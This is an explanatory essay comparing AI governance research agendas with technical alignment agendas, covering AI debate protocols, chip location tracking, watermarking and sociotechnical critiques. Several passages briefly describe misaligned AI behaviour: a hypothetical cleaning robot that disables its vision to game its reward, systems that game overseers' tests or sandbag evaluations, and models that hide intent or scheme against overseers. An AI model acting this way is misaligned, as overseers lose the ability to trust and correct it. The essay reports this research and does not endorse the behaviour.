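# How AI governance research agendas differ from technical alignment agendas

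## What the two kinds of research agenda look like

A research agenda is a published statement of what people in a field should study, usually with reasons and a few starting points. Universities, companies, government bodies and funders write these agendas, partly to recruit researchers and to tell one another which problems they consider unsolved. Most agendas on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) belong to either AI governance or technical alignment.

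AI alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, describes the field slightly more broadly in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, including the work of keeping AI under human oversight and control. AI governance is the study and design of the norms, laws, policies and institutions under which people build and use AI.

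Alignment agendas mostly list problems for researchers to solve, while governance agendas mostly list questions whose answers should help decision-makers. A decision-maker here is any person or body able to act on an answer, such as an official, a legislator, a company's leader or board, or a funder. This description is rough, and people disagree about how deep the difference goes.

### Two early agendas

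The best-known early agenda on the technical side dates from June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", chose five, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
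- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for a room free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside lost phones, but people can answer its questions about ownership only now and then.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that worked in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor.

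Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the designer knows the right objective but evaluating it often is impractical. Exploration and distributional shift cause problems in learning even when the objective is right.

For each problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested approaches and experiments, and they often pointed out how a simple approach would fail. To limit side effects, for example, one might penalise a robot for any difference between the room's current state and its starting state. But that robot would also resist changes made by other people. One could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still. This works better, but it breaks down when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because stopping suddenly is then no longer passive. Olah (2016) announced the paper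 on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presenting it as a remedy for a discussion that had so far been mostly hypothetical and speculative.

Other researchers took up the list. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), about a branch of AI in which programs improve through variation and selection, adopted the five headings as its framework. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to explain the subject, alongside a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that widened the scope to monitoring and systemic effects. Scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI work that people cannot easily check themselves, has since grown into a research programme of its own. Government money followed in July 2025, when UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project. The institute reported more than 800 applications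 from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, by which time OpenAI, Microsoft and other partners had helped bring the total to £27 million. Later that year, it wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The corresponding governance agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), came two years later. It described the task as devising the norms, policies and institutions that would give the world the best chance of developing and using advanced AI well. To motivate this work, Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory that expects, with a big push, to reach superhuman ability in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. The scenario raises the question of how to advise that laboratory and the governments watching it.

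Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters and compared them to building a new city. The *technical landscape* corresponds to the city's materials and constraints, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. This cluster covers what AI systems could become able to do, how quickly (an appendix deals with forecasting), and what making them safe would require. *AI politics* corresponds to the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses. It covers surveillance, unemployment, industrial policy and the danger of a race between states. *Ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan. It covers which values the institutions should serve and which mechanisms could get powerful parties to accept them.

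In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues chose five problems and worked through possible solutions. Dafoe set out a very large number of questions, warned that the result could feel like a "firehose", and deliberately gave no strong advice about which to take first. He told researchers to look for questions that are important, tractable, neglected and suited to their own skills, and he considered a question more likely to be important if it directly informs an urgent policy decision. Amodei and colleagues did not use an equivalent policy test, and instead chose problems for their relevance to current AI systems and readiness for experiment.

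In 2018 Dafoe called scholarly attention to AI governance negligible. By 2026 AI companies were writing governance agendas and funding the research. In May Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published questions for its internal research body in *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026). The questions cover the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, the effects of AI systems on the people who use them, and the use of AI to do research, including research on AI. In July more than 200 economists, executives and researchers urged policymakers to prioritize research on the economic effects of AI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The same month Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on how to prepare society for those effects (*A research agenda for the Economic Futures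 Research Fund*, 2026).

### A problem: improving debate between AI systems

UK AISI arranged the Alignment Project's agenda by academic discipline. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute advises visitors to go straight to their own subject rather than read in order. One subject is computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. The agenda's page on the subject, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes an entry titled "Complexity-Theoretic Approaches to Improving Debate Protocols".

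The entry on debate has four parts, and most other entries on the page follow the same plan. The *problem summary* describes debate, names its main versions, and states that each falls short in some way. *Why this matters* connects debate to scalable oversight in two sentences. *Examples of subproblems* lists ten, some of them precise enough to hand to a doctoral student. *Suggestions to learn more* lists the papers a newcomer should read.

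Debate is a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for questions too complicated for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems, called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two well-prepared opponents think will decide the question, not a full comparison of the two places. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues said that whether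 this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

They also gave a theoretical argument. Let *H* be a quick check that the judge can carry out. Unaided, the judge can answer a question *q* only if *H(q)* settles it. If an AI system can supply evidence *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* for which *H(q, x)* holds". With an opponent who can reply, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H(q, x, y)* holds". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow in step with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the prime numbers below some huge limit. Alice states the total for the whole range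 and for its lower half, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. If her overall total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too. Bob says which, and they keep dividing the range this way until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

The argument assumes that Bob can always tell which half is false. Real systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest Alice can exploit that. She can claim that a very large product of two primes has no factors, divide the possible factors into ranges, and declare each range empty. Both debaters can quickly confirm that a factor exists, but neither can find it, so Bob cannot say which range to examine. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

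Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, addressed this problem by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He only gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and say in which direction. If one part in *q* is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each part a 1/*q* chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks, he will probably be off by only 1/*q*, so she gains very little. The protocol requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not overturn the conclusion. Some correct arguments fail this condition, so the protocol rejects them too.

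This is the background to the fourth subproblem in UK AISI's list. The main theorem guarantees that a good enough Bob exists and that he needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice. The proof builds him by repeated correction. It starts with a Bob who treats all patterns of answers as equally likely, finds a way Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth, adjusts them to remove it, then repeats. A standard result guarantees that this takes fairly few corrections, so the finished Bob is small. However, each correction requires the true answers, and obtaining those takes exponential time, meaning a running time that multiplies with each step up in the size of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the procedure "cannot be run". UK AISI thinks the exponential time is probably unavoidable, and wants somebody to prove it or find a counterexample. It also invites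 a better definition of stability, and assumptions under which a fast version would work.

An answer to the central request would be a mathematical result, either a proof that no fast procedure can produce such a Bob or a fast procedure that does. A complexity theorist could supply it after reading one or two papers, without knowing much about how language models work or having any view on AI policy. UK AISI intended this. In its May 2025 account of its strategy, it described breaking alignment proposals into well-defined subproblems within existing fields, then funding specialists who were not yet working on alignment.

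Work of this kind followed. The theorists Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas at Austin found an error in the main theorem of prover-estimator debate, which came from the definition of stability. They fixed it and are listed as authors on the revised paper of July 2026. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

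Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it. Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random among the papers she counts as support, his chance of finding a misdescribed one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number *ρ*, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. If each part is itself open to debate, down through *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/*ρ^d*. The number of debates needed to expose a lie therefore grows roughly with *ρ^d*, whereas checking every part would take *q^d* steps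 if there are *q* parts at each level. With 99 papers at each of three levels and a *ρ* of 4, that is roughly 64 debates compared with 970,299 steps.

Bob's choices in this protocol come from a linear program, which is routine to solve, so the protocol avoids the step that could not be run. Read strictly, this does not meet UK AISI's request, which was for a proof about the old protocol. Li and colleagues did prove that a protocol needs on the order of *ρ^d* questions if it can only question the human judge and cannot use any knowledge of how the judge reaches an answer. To improve on that limit, a protocol will have to use such knowledge.

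AI models can now help produce such a proof. *Marton's conjecture in polynomial time* (2026) turns a proof that something exists into a fast algorithm for finding it, which is similar to what the fourth subproblem calls for, though the mathematics is unrelated to debate. The paper credits ChatGPT 5.6 Sol with suggesting both the algorithm and the proof strategy. The Alignment Project supported the researchers' access to ChatGPT Pro. The model succeeded only when the researchers directed it to a particular earlier proof, and open-ended requests failed. The researchers then checked and simplified the argument.

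### A question: slowing or speeding the spread of AI

The second entry, "Can AI diffusion be modulated?", comes from the Anthropic Institute's agenda of May 2026. Diffusion means the spread of AI through firms and occupations. The entry is listed under broad labour market impacts and consists of the title and three sentences. It has no subproblems or reading list, and the only explanation of why the question matters is a general paragraph at the start of the section on the economy.

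Anthropic notes that central banks use "dials" to moderate inflation, such as the policy rate and forward guidance. The policy rate is the interest rate a central bank sets, and raising it slows spending by making borrowing more expensive. Forward guidance is what the bank announces about its future intentions, which can change people's behaviour before the rate moves. Anthropic then asks whether AI companies, acting as an industry and in partnership with government, might have similar dials for controlling how fast AI spreads in particular sectors, and whether turning them would have a clear public benefit.

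Anthropic doesn't propose any specific dial. Possibilities include prices, access to the strongest models, or conditions of use for a particular profession. The comparison to a central bank is useful mainly for showing how much is missing. A central bank typically has a legal mandate, an agreed measure of inflation, and decades of experience with the effects of rate changes. It also sets one rate for a whole economy, whereas someone setting dials by sector would have to decide, for example, that hospitals should get AI sooner and law firms later. Nobody currently has a mandate to do that. Measurement is further along, since Anthropic already publishes an Economic Index of how people use its models and promises more detailed and more frequent data.

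An answer would therefore need several kinds of work. An economist might look for occasions when a company changed its prices or restricted access, and estimate whether adoption in some sector rose or fell as a result. A competition lawyer would need to say whether rival companies may legally agree on such a thing. Even if both reports are encouraging, the closing question is still open, because slower adoption in law firms might protect trainees while keeping legal advice expensive for everybody else. Research can estimate the size of both effects, but weighing them requires a judgement about whose interests count for how much, and two people could accept every estimate and still disagree about the dial. The likely product is a report with options, estimates and a recommendation. A well-supported "no" would also be useful, since a government that knows it cannot control the pace can put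 its effort into retraining or income support.

No single discipline covers all this, and the companies hold some of the best evidence. Anthropic describes the Institute's staff as machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, and it invites outsiders to work on the questions as fellows for four months at a time. Four months is enough to study one dial in one sector, but probably not the whole question. The Institute's later work addresses that question only indirectly. In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the economy under AI, and the case for slowing diffusion surely depends on which scenario one expects. Fortune reported that the company did not say which was most likely.

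### Exceptions on both sides

These two entries are useful illustrations because they lie far apart, but they don't show how large or how common the difference is. The debate entry is not typical of alignment research. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI says it deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks the field underrates, and a list with many experiments on existing models would have been a less clear example. Even on the complexity theory page, some items are loosely defined. UK AISI asks there how anyone can determine, in practice, whether two pieces of evidence are independent, and a final entry on "moonshots" has no subproblems.

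The two kinds of agenda also overlap in subject matter. The Alignment Project has a research area for economics, and UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* focuses on incentives and equilibria, which are familiar to anyone who designs institutions. One of the project's first 60 grants went to a team including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study the "rules of the game" around AI systems already in use. The intended users of the results include policymakers. The Anthropic Institute asks what measurements would reveal the speed of AI research, and whether an AI agent acting without direct human control can have a unique identity that it reliably reports. Lawyers might want an answer to the second question, though engineers would have to make such an identity work.

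## Three views of how deep the difference goes

Some researchers treat alignment and governance as two different kinds of work. Others see a spectrum, with many projects falling between the two, and a third group thinks the division is misleading. The disagreement affects practical questions, such as which experts should judge a grant proposal and whether a computer scientist who wants to help a regulator has to change fields.

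### A difference in kind

For Dafoe, AI safety, his term for the technical side, is about how people build AI, while AI governance is about the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. He added in a footnote that the two can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work needed to build beneficial AI, which would put every such project in exactly one field.

Dafoe wanted governance in this sense to give the people who build and use advanced AI the right goals and incentives, enough time and training, and an organisation that supports them. None of these is a feature of a computer program. A laboratory could have a reliable method for controlling its models and still not use it because a rival is three months behind.

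Institutions also consist of people who respond to advice, which is the best reason to think the difference is one of kind. A finding about companies may stop being true because companies have read it, which can't happen to a theorem like the one Li and colleagues proved about debate between AI systems. Suppose a researcher shows that the leading laboratory is a year ahead of its nearest competitor and advises it to spend six months of that lead on safety tests. If the competitor sees the same report, it learns that the leader may be about to slow down and has a reason to speed up. The lead that made the advice sensible then shrinks, although the researcher made no mistake. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, which holds that a regularity found under one policy may vanish under another because people adjust to the change.

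Many of Dafoe's questions about AI politics have this feature. He asked when governments and other actors will become concerned about AI, and what their "AI Sputnik" moments might be. He also thought that the perception of AI's military potential could alone set off a heavily funded race between states. In the same passage he cited work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the harm of describing AI development as a race. If they are right, a governance researcher's choice of words can affect the outcome.

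Companies' safety commitments can depend on other people's choices in the same way, whereas the theory of debate doesn't depend on what competing mathematicians decide to do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a taskforce for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. Under such a clause, a company could consider pushing ahead with unsafe models if its competitors do. The EU's AI Office stressed that companies may invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. Even so, predicting how careful one of these companies will be next year requires predicting what its rivals will do, and they are making the same kind of guess about it.

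A good objection, drawn from Dafoe's own agenda, is that AI systems may respond to scrutiny too. He compared aligning an AI system to regulating a firm. Lawmakers try to make the pursuit of profit produce social value, but some firms find ways to profit without doing so, as Volkswagen did when it deceived regulators about emissions. He also warned that testing may not be enough for an advanced AI system, because the system may be able to model its overseers and game their tests. In *Position*, a paper on the competing meanings of "alignment", Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) cite research on models that "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, during evaluations, and evidence that training a model to write inoffensive reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

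A defender of the distinction can reply that the two cases differ in how much control the researcher has. A developer can copy a model, run the same test a thousand times, then change one thing and run it again, but nobody can rerun 2026 with a different export law. A developer may also retrain a model that cheats, whereas an official may not retrain voters who reject a recommendation, because they are entitled to reject it. This reply preserves a difference in kind, but bases it on consent and the chance to experiment rather than on the idea that only institutions react to being studied.

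Governance conclusions can also depend on technical quantities. Dafoe asked how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, computing power, talent and testing time, a relationship he called the "safety production function". Preventing catastrophe adds 1 to 10% to the cost of developing a system in his "easy" case and more than 100% in his "hard" case. He expected modest trade-offs between safety and performance to be manageable without radical new institutions, and steep ones to call for more extreme measures. A single alignment result could therefore overturn a whole set of policy recommendations. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists the difficulty of alignment among the "technical parameters" of the governance problem and declines to engage in "restrictive boundary policing" about what belongs to the field.

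A field can depend on another and remain separate from it, as bridge design depends on metallurgy. But Dafoe's categories are exclusive, and it is hard to say which one includes a person who measures the cost of safety so that a government can decide what to require.

### Two ends of one range

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. This work can identify where someone needs to intervene, help assess whether a proposed measure would work, and provide ways to enforce or encourage compliance. The paper looks somewhat like an alignment agenda because it lists problems for technical researchers and research funders, but the solutions would mostly be used by regulators and auditors.

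Their taxonomy has two dimensions. One consists of targets along the AI value chain, from inputs to use: data, compute (the chips and computing time that AI needs), algorithms and models, and deployment. The other consists of six governance capacities, which the think tank interface glosses in its summary, interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, roughly as follows:

- Assessment: evaluating systems for safety, fairness, robustness and effectiveness.
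- Access: letting suitable people examine systems and data without giving up security or privacy.
- Verification: confirming that systems and their owners comply with the rules.
- Security: protecting systems from theft, manipulation and unauthorised use.
- Operationalization: turning governance goals into standards and working practices.
- Ecosystem monitoring: following trends in how people develop and use AI.

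A typical problem pairs a capacity, such as verification, with a target, such as compute. One such problem is how to establish where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions, so a regulator would like to know whether a chip sold to a data centre in Germany is still there.

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away. If a server in Frankfurt gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in China. The owner can make the chip look farther away by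 delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer.

All this assumes that the key has stayed inside the chip. If a smuggler can extract it, a small computer in Germany can answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Preventing that is a hardware security problem. Somebody also has to run the servers and decide what to do when a chip stops answering, which could mean smuggling or just a broken cable. A foreign customer may also object to an American agency knowing where its equipment is. The questions range from physics to administration to diplomacy, with no obvious boundaries between the fields.

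Legislators have been arguing about this problem since May 2025, when some of them introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress. The draft would allow tracking by inspection, company attestation or location signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chipmaker Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites an MIT Technology Review interview. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account. By mid-November senators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. At the end of the month Nvidia expanded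 its own sales restrictions and tracking, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Whether a chip can report its location is an engineering question, and Nvidia's engineers were well placed to answer it. But in public the answer was also a bargaining position, so legislators could not simply look it up. Even if chips can report their location, tracking them may not be worthwhile. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, considers whether tracking is viable, whether it is cost-effective, and how much it would help enforcement.

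Reuel and Bucknall had already argued, with two other researchers, that governments were writing rules that assumed techniques nobody yet had. In *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper calling for more technical research and talent in AI governance, they compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of the art. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but no method existed for checking whether somebody was training a large model. Governments were also short of technical experts. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, according to figures the paper cites. It also describes how American aviation officials classified flight-control software on the Boeing 737 as low-risk without fully understanding it, and the software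 was later implicated in crashes.

One of their main examples is AI-generated content. An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 called for work on labelling and detecting such content. Reuel and colleagues judged that marking had advanced a good deal, but that detecting unmarked content was still difficult for text, images, audio and video. Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU went ahead with similar requirements in Article 50 of the AI Act, whose detection rules Reuel and Bucknall had called "currently unrealizable".

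Dent (2026), in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency*, reported in early August that those requirements had become enforceable. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output in a machine-readable form, and they risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its Claude models, and experts have rejected the claim that marking makes the writing worse, as Uuk noted.

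Marking text solves only part of the problem, as one well-known method shows. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, with a new division at each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured half. In 200 words of ordinary prose, there should be about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, which would rarely happen by chance. But a low count proves little, because the text may come from a person, from a model whose operator left out the marking, or from a marked passage that somebody has paraphrased. The marks the EU has obtained from companies that comply therefore do not help anyone recognise the output of companies that don't.

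Reuel and Bucknall place technical AI governance inside governance and apart from alignment, not between the two fields. Checking a chip's location, for example, does not show whether the models running on it pursue their designers' goals. One could accept their whole taxonomy and still agree with Dafoe that there are two kinds of work, and that engineers do some of both.

Reuel and Bucknall acknowledge some overlap with safety research, such as in evaluations. A test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack can show its developer what to fix and help a regulator decide whether to permit its release. The objection is stronger against the idea of a single line, because method and purpose can vary separately. The theorem about debate and the location check both use technical methods, but the theorem is meant to make AI systems behave, while the check is meant to help an institution act.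 Anthropic's question about slowing the spread of AI also serves institutions but mostly needs economics and law, and some alignment researchers use social science. Somebody who believes in a range can accept this and say that projects differ by degree on two scales, one for method and one for purpose. This is less tidy than one range with two ends and a middle, but it fits the examples better.

Better tools also have limits. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must attend to possible biases in their data. Reuel and colleagues observe that this requires a definition of fairness, on which there is no general agreement. If 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 from another, a perfect classifier selects 50 and 20. This is fair if fairness means treating qualified people alike, but unfair if it means selecting the same share of each group.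 Improving the classifier can't settle which definition the law should require.

### One subject, wrongly divided

Critics of the division think this happens throughout alignment research. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, treats AI systems as parts of larger systems that include people, organisations and laws. Its 15 proposals include liability law and experiments on public deliberation alongside interpretability (the study of how models produce their outputs) and tests of the reward models that score a system's answers during training.

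Researchers have proposed formal methods for combining many people's preferences into one objective that a developer can program. Curtis and colleagues consider these methods useful, but their main argument is that the methods cannot settle who has a say, how to measure what those people prefer, or how to combine the results.

Suppose a company must decide whether its AI system should answer medical questions in full, answer with warnings, or refuse. Of the people affected, 40% rank the options in that order. Another 35% prefer warnings, then refusal, then full answers. The remaining 25% prefer refusal, then full answers, then warnings, because they think warnings give false confidence. Full answers beat warnings by 65 to 35, and warnings beat refusal by 75 to 25, but refusal beats full answers by 60 to 40, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Now suppose that the last group does not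 use the product and the company surveys only its customers. The cycle disappears, and full answers beat either alternative by 40 to 35. The company has settled the question by choosing whom to survey, and no voting formula could have shown whether that choice was right.

Curtis and colleagues therefore want research on institutions that could make such choices legitimately. They propose to work out what a good deliberative process should achieve, test different processes against that standard, and publish the results in a form practitioners can use. Most importantly, they say, the processes must have real power over decisions, since otherwise companies could use them for "democracy washing". They also imagine connecting these institutions to the AI systems, perhaps by giving certain groups a veto over how a system behaves. That work would draw on constitutional law as much as on machine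 learning.

Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, extends the criticism to the organisations that run AI systems. He distinguishes technical alignment, in which a system carries out its operator's intentions, from sociotechnical alignment, in which the system and the institutions around it serve collective welfare. A video platform's algorithm may maximise viewing time as its owner intends and still be bad for the people watching. He draws on the full-stack alignment framework, which examines the AI system, the organisation deploying it and the wider institutional setting together. He calls regulation a "value translation layer" that turns public values into duties such as impact assessments.

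He then compares countries and finds that they translate different values. The EU starts from fundamental rights, China from social stability and state security, and South Africa from sovereignty and development. This is good evidence that "public values" do not amount to a single target, but weaker evidence that alignment research needs to take a different form. A developer who had to satisfy all three governments in turn would have even more use for a general technique that makes a system follow whatever target somebody sets.

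The word "alignment" is ambiguous even among technical researchers. Jha and colleagues ask, for each use of the term, what is supposed to be aligned and to what, and they distinguish three ideals. *Task reliability* means that a system does what its developers or users want. *Social judiciousness* means that a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. *Takeover avoidance* means that very capable future systems do not work towards outcomes that people would reject. The usual definition of alignment, in which a system pursues its designers' goals, is closest to task reliability.

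Progress towards one ideal can undermine another. A recommendation algorithm that maximises clicks is reliable, but it may be socially harmful if it encourages addiction. Making a language model less prone to invent facts reduces misinformation, but somebody worried about an AI takeover may object that a model with a more accurate picture of its situation is better able to scheme against its overseers. Jha and colleagues do not know how often such conflicts arise, and they leave the question of whether reducing invented facts makes a model better at scheming to future experiments. They accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals with few drawbacks, but they deny that anyone has shown the ideals to be broadly complementary.

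The ambiguity also matters to regulators. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment "with human intent" but does not specify which ideal that means. An official who orders an alignment audit to check for demographic bias could instead receive a test of whether the model can copy itself to other computers.

Many alignment researchers would answer this criticism by saying that someone still has to work out how to make a system pursue whatever goal society chooses. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it won't see any mess. People can recognize this as a failure without public deliberation, and a way to prevent such failures would be valuable under any government.

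The critics can reply that many methods rely on a person's judgment, and that it matters who the person is. Debate between AI systems, for example, ends with a human judge. The theorems about debate take the judge's verdicts as given, which is harmless when the question is whether a number is prime, but the choice of judge may decide the result when the question is whether a summary of an election dispute is fair. The choice of people whose ratings shape a reward model matters in the same way. So the criticism is strong where researchers have to say what a system should aim at, and much weaker where the system fails at an aim that nobody disputes.

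Jha and colleagues do not fully support merging the fields either. They point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it a low priority must think it unlikely. Public deliberation may inform this disagreement about facts but cannot resolve it. Their first recommendation is to keep policy distinctions separate from distinctions of scientific scope, which is closer to Dafoe's division of labour than to a single sociotechnical field.

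### What each view predicts

If these views differ in substance, people who hold them should expect to find different things in the agendas. The people who proposed these views did not frame them as predictions, but their arguments suggest some.

| | A difference in kind | A range | One subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audience** | Researchers use alignment results; decision-makers use governance results | The audience depends on the problem, and many problems have both | Affected people have a claim on both kinds of work |
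| **Timing** | Governance findings go out of date as people react; theorems keep | Technical work takes on legal deadlines once a rule depends on it | Targets for alignment need revision as societies and their values change |
| **Methods** | Proofs and experiments on one side, the study of people and institutions on the other | The mixture varies from project to project | Alignment itself needs social science |
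| **Forecasting** | Central to governance, where it must include people's reactions; marginal to alignment | Important wherever a tool has to be ready by a certain date | Alignment agendas should forecast social effects too |
| **Completion** | Alignment problems can have final solutions; governance answers hold for a time | A tool can be finished while the rule that uses it remains in dispute | Neither is finished for good, because people can revise what they want |

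The row on methods is a weak test of the three views. Social scientists working on alignment would be evidence only against a strict reading of Dafoe's footnote, since the other two views allow for them. A better test is whether alignment problems can be solved once and for all. The view that the difference is one of kind requires most of them to be like the theorem about debate, which needs no further work once someone has proved it. The critics' description is better if many of these problems need a new decision about whose judgement counts each time the users or the country change.

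## Who the answers are for

Research agendas are written for the people who might do the research and the people who might use the results. In theoretical alignment work, these are often the same people. For example, theorists corrected and then simplified the protocol for debate between AI systems. An AI company may one day use debate to train a model, but theorists can make progress without talking to AI companies. Governance researchers usually want someone outside their field to act on their findings. Alignment agendas are therefore plausibly written for researchers, and governance agendas for decision-makers.

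### The readers that agendas name

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, spent most of its history on technical alignment, but in 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a governance agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The team hopes the agenda's questions will help the US national security community and AI governance researchers prevent catastrophe. The questions fall under four scenarios. In one, governments build an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development on demand) and eventually use it to halt development worldwide. In another, the United States races to develop advanced AI and control it alone. The other two are continued private development with little regulation, and a stand-off in which states slow one another down by threatening sabotage.

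MIRI openly prefers the halt. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, and as high under both the American project and light regulation. This makes the national security community a slightly awkward audience, because it would presumably help run the American project that MIRI advises against. MIRI therefore argues that an Off Switch would be worth having even for people who are sceptical about alignment risks, since it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. One of its research questions is how to get different actors to support building the switch. Unlike the theory of debate, MIRI's research programme therefore includes persuading its readers.

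MIRI expects to make progress on only a small subset of the questions and encourages other researchers to take up the rest.

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. Its *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (2025), subtitled "a research agenda for policymakers and researchers", groups 12 main questions and 45 sub-questions under three things that policymakers need: a basic understanding of AI agents, an assessment of their impacts, and an evaluation of possible interventions. For example, an official considering an agent that books travel might want to know how people use it, then how often it spends their money wrongly, and then whether a compulsory confirmation step would prevent those losses. This order follows the steps of a policy decision, whereas an engineer trying to make the agent more reliable would probably start with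 its errors.

Partnership on AI also wants policymakers to produce some of the evidence. It recommends testbeds and sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. It wants officials to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules, which is a position on policy. Someone who expects serious harm within a year might agree that all 45 sub-questions are worth asking but object to delaying prescriptive rules until they are answered.

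Anthropic names the widest range of readers for its Institute's research: outside organisations, governments and the public. It also expects the research to influence its own decisions, including how it releases technology, and to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company working for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic developed the agenda with the trust. Some of the questions suit this internal audience well, such as how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, to test the decisions of laboratory leaders, boards and governments.

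An audience inside the company can act on the Institute's findings without waiting for a law, and the Institute can use data that outsiders lack. But the trust will depend on the company it oversees for some of its evidence. If the Institute's economists found that a profitable product was doing harm, they would be reporting it to their employer.

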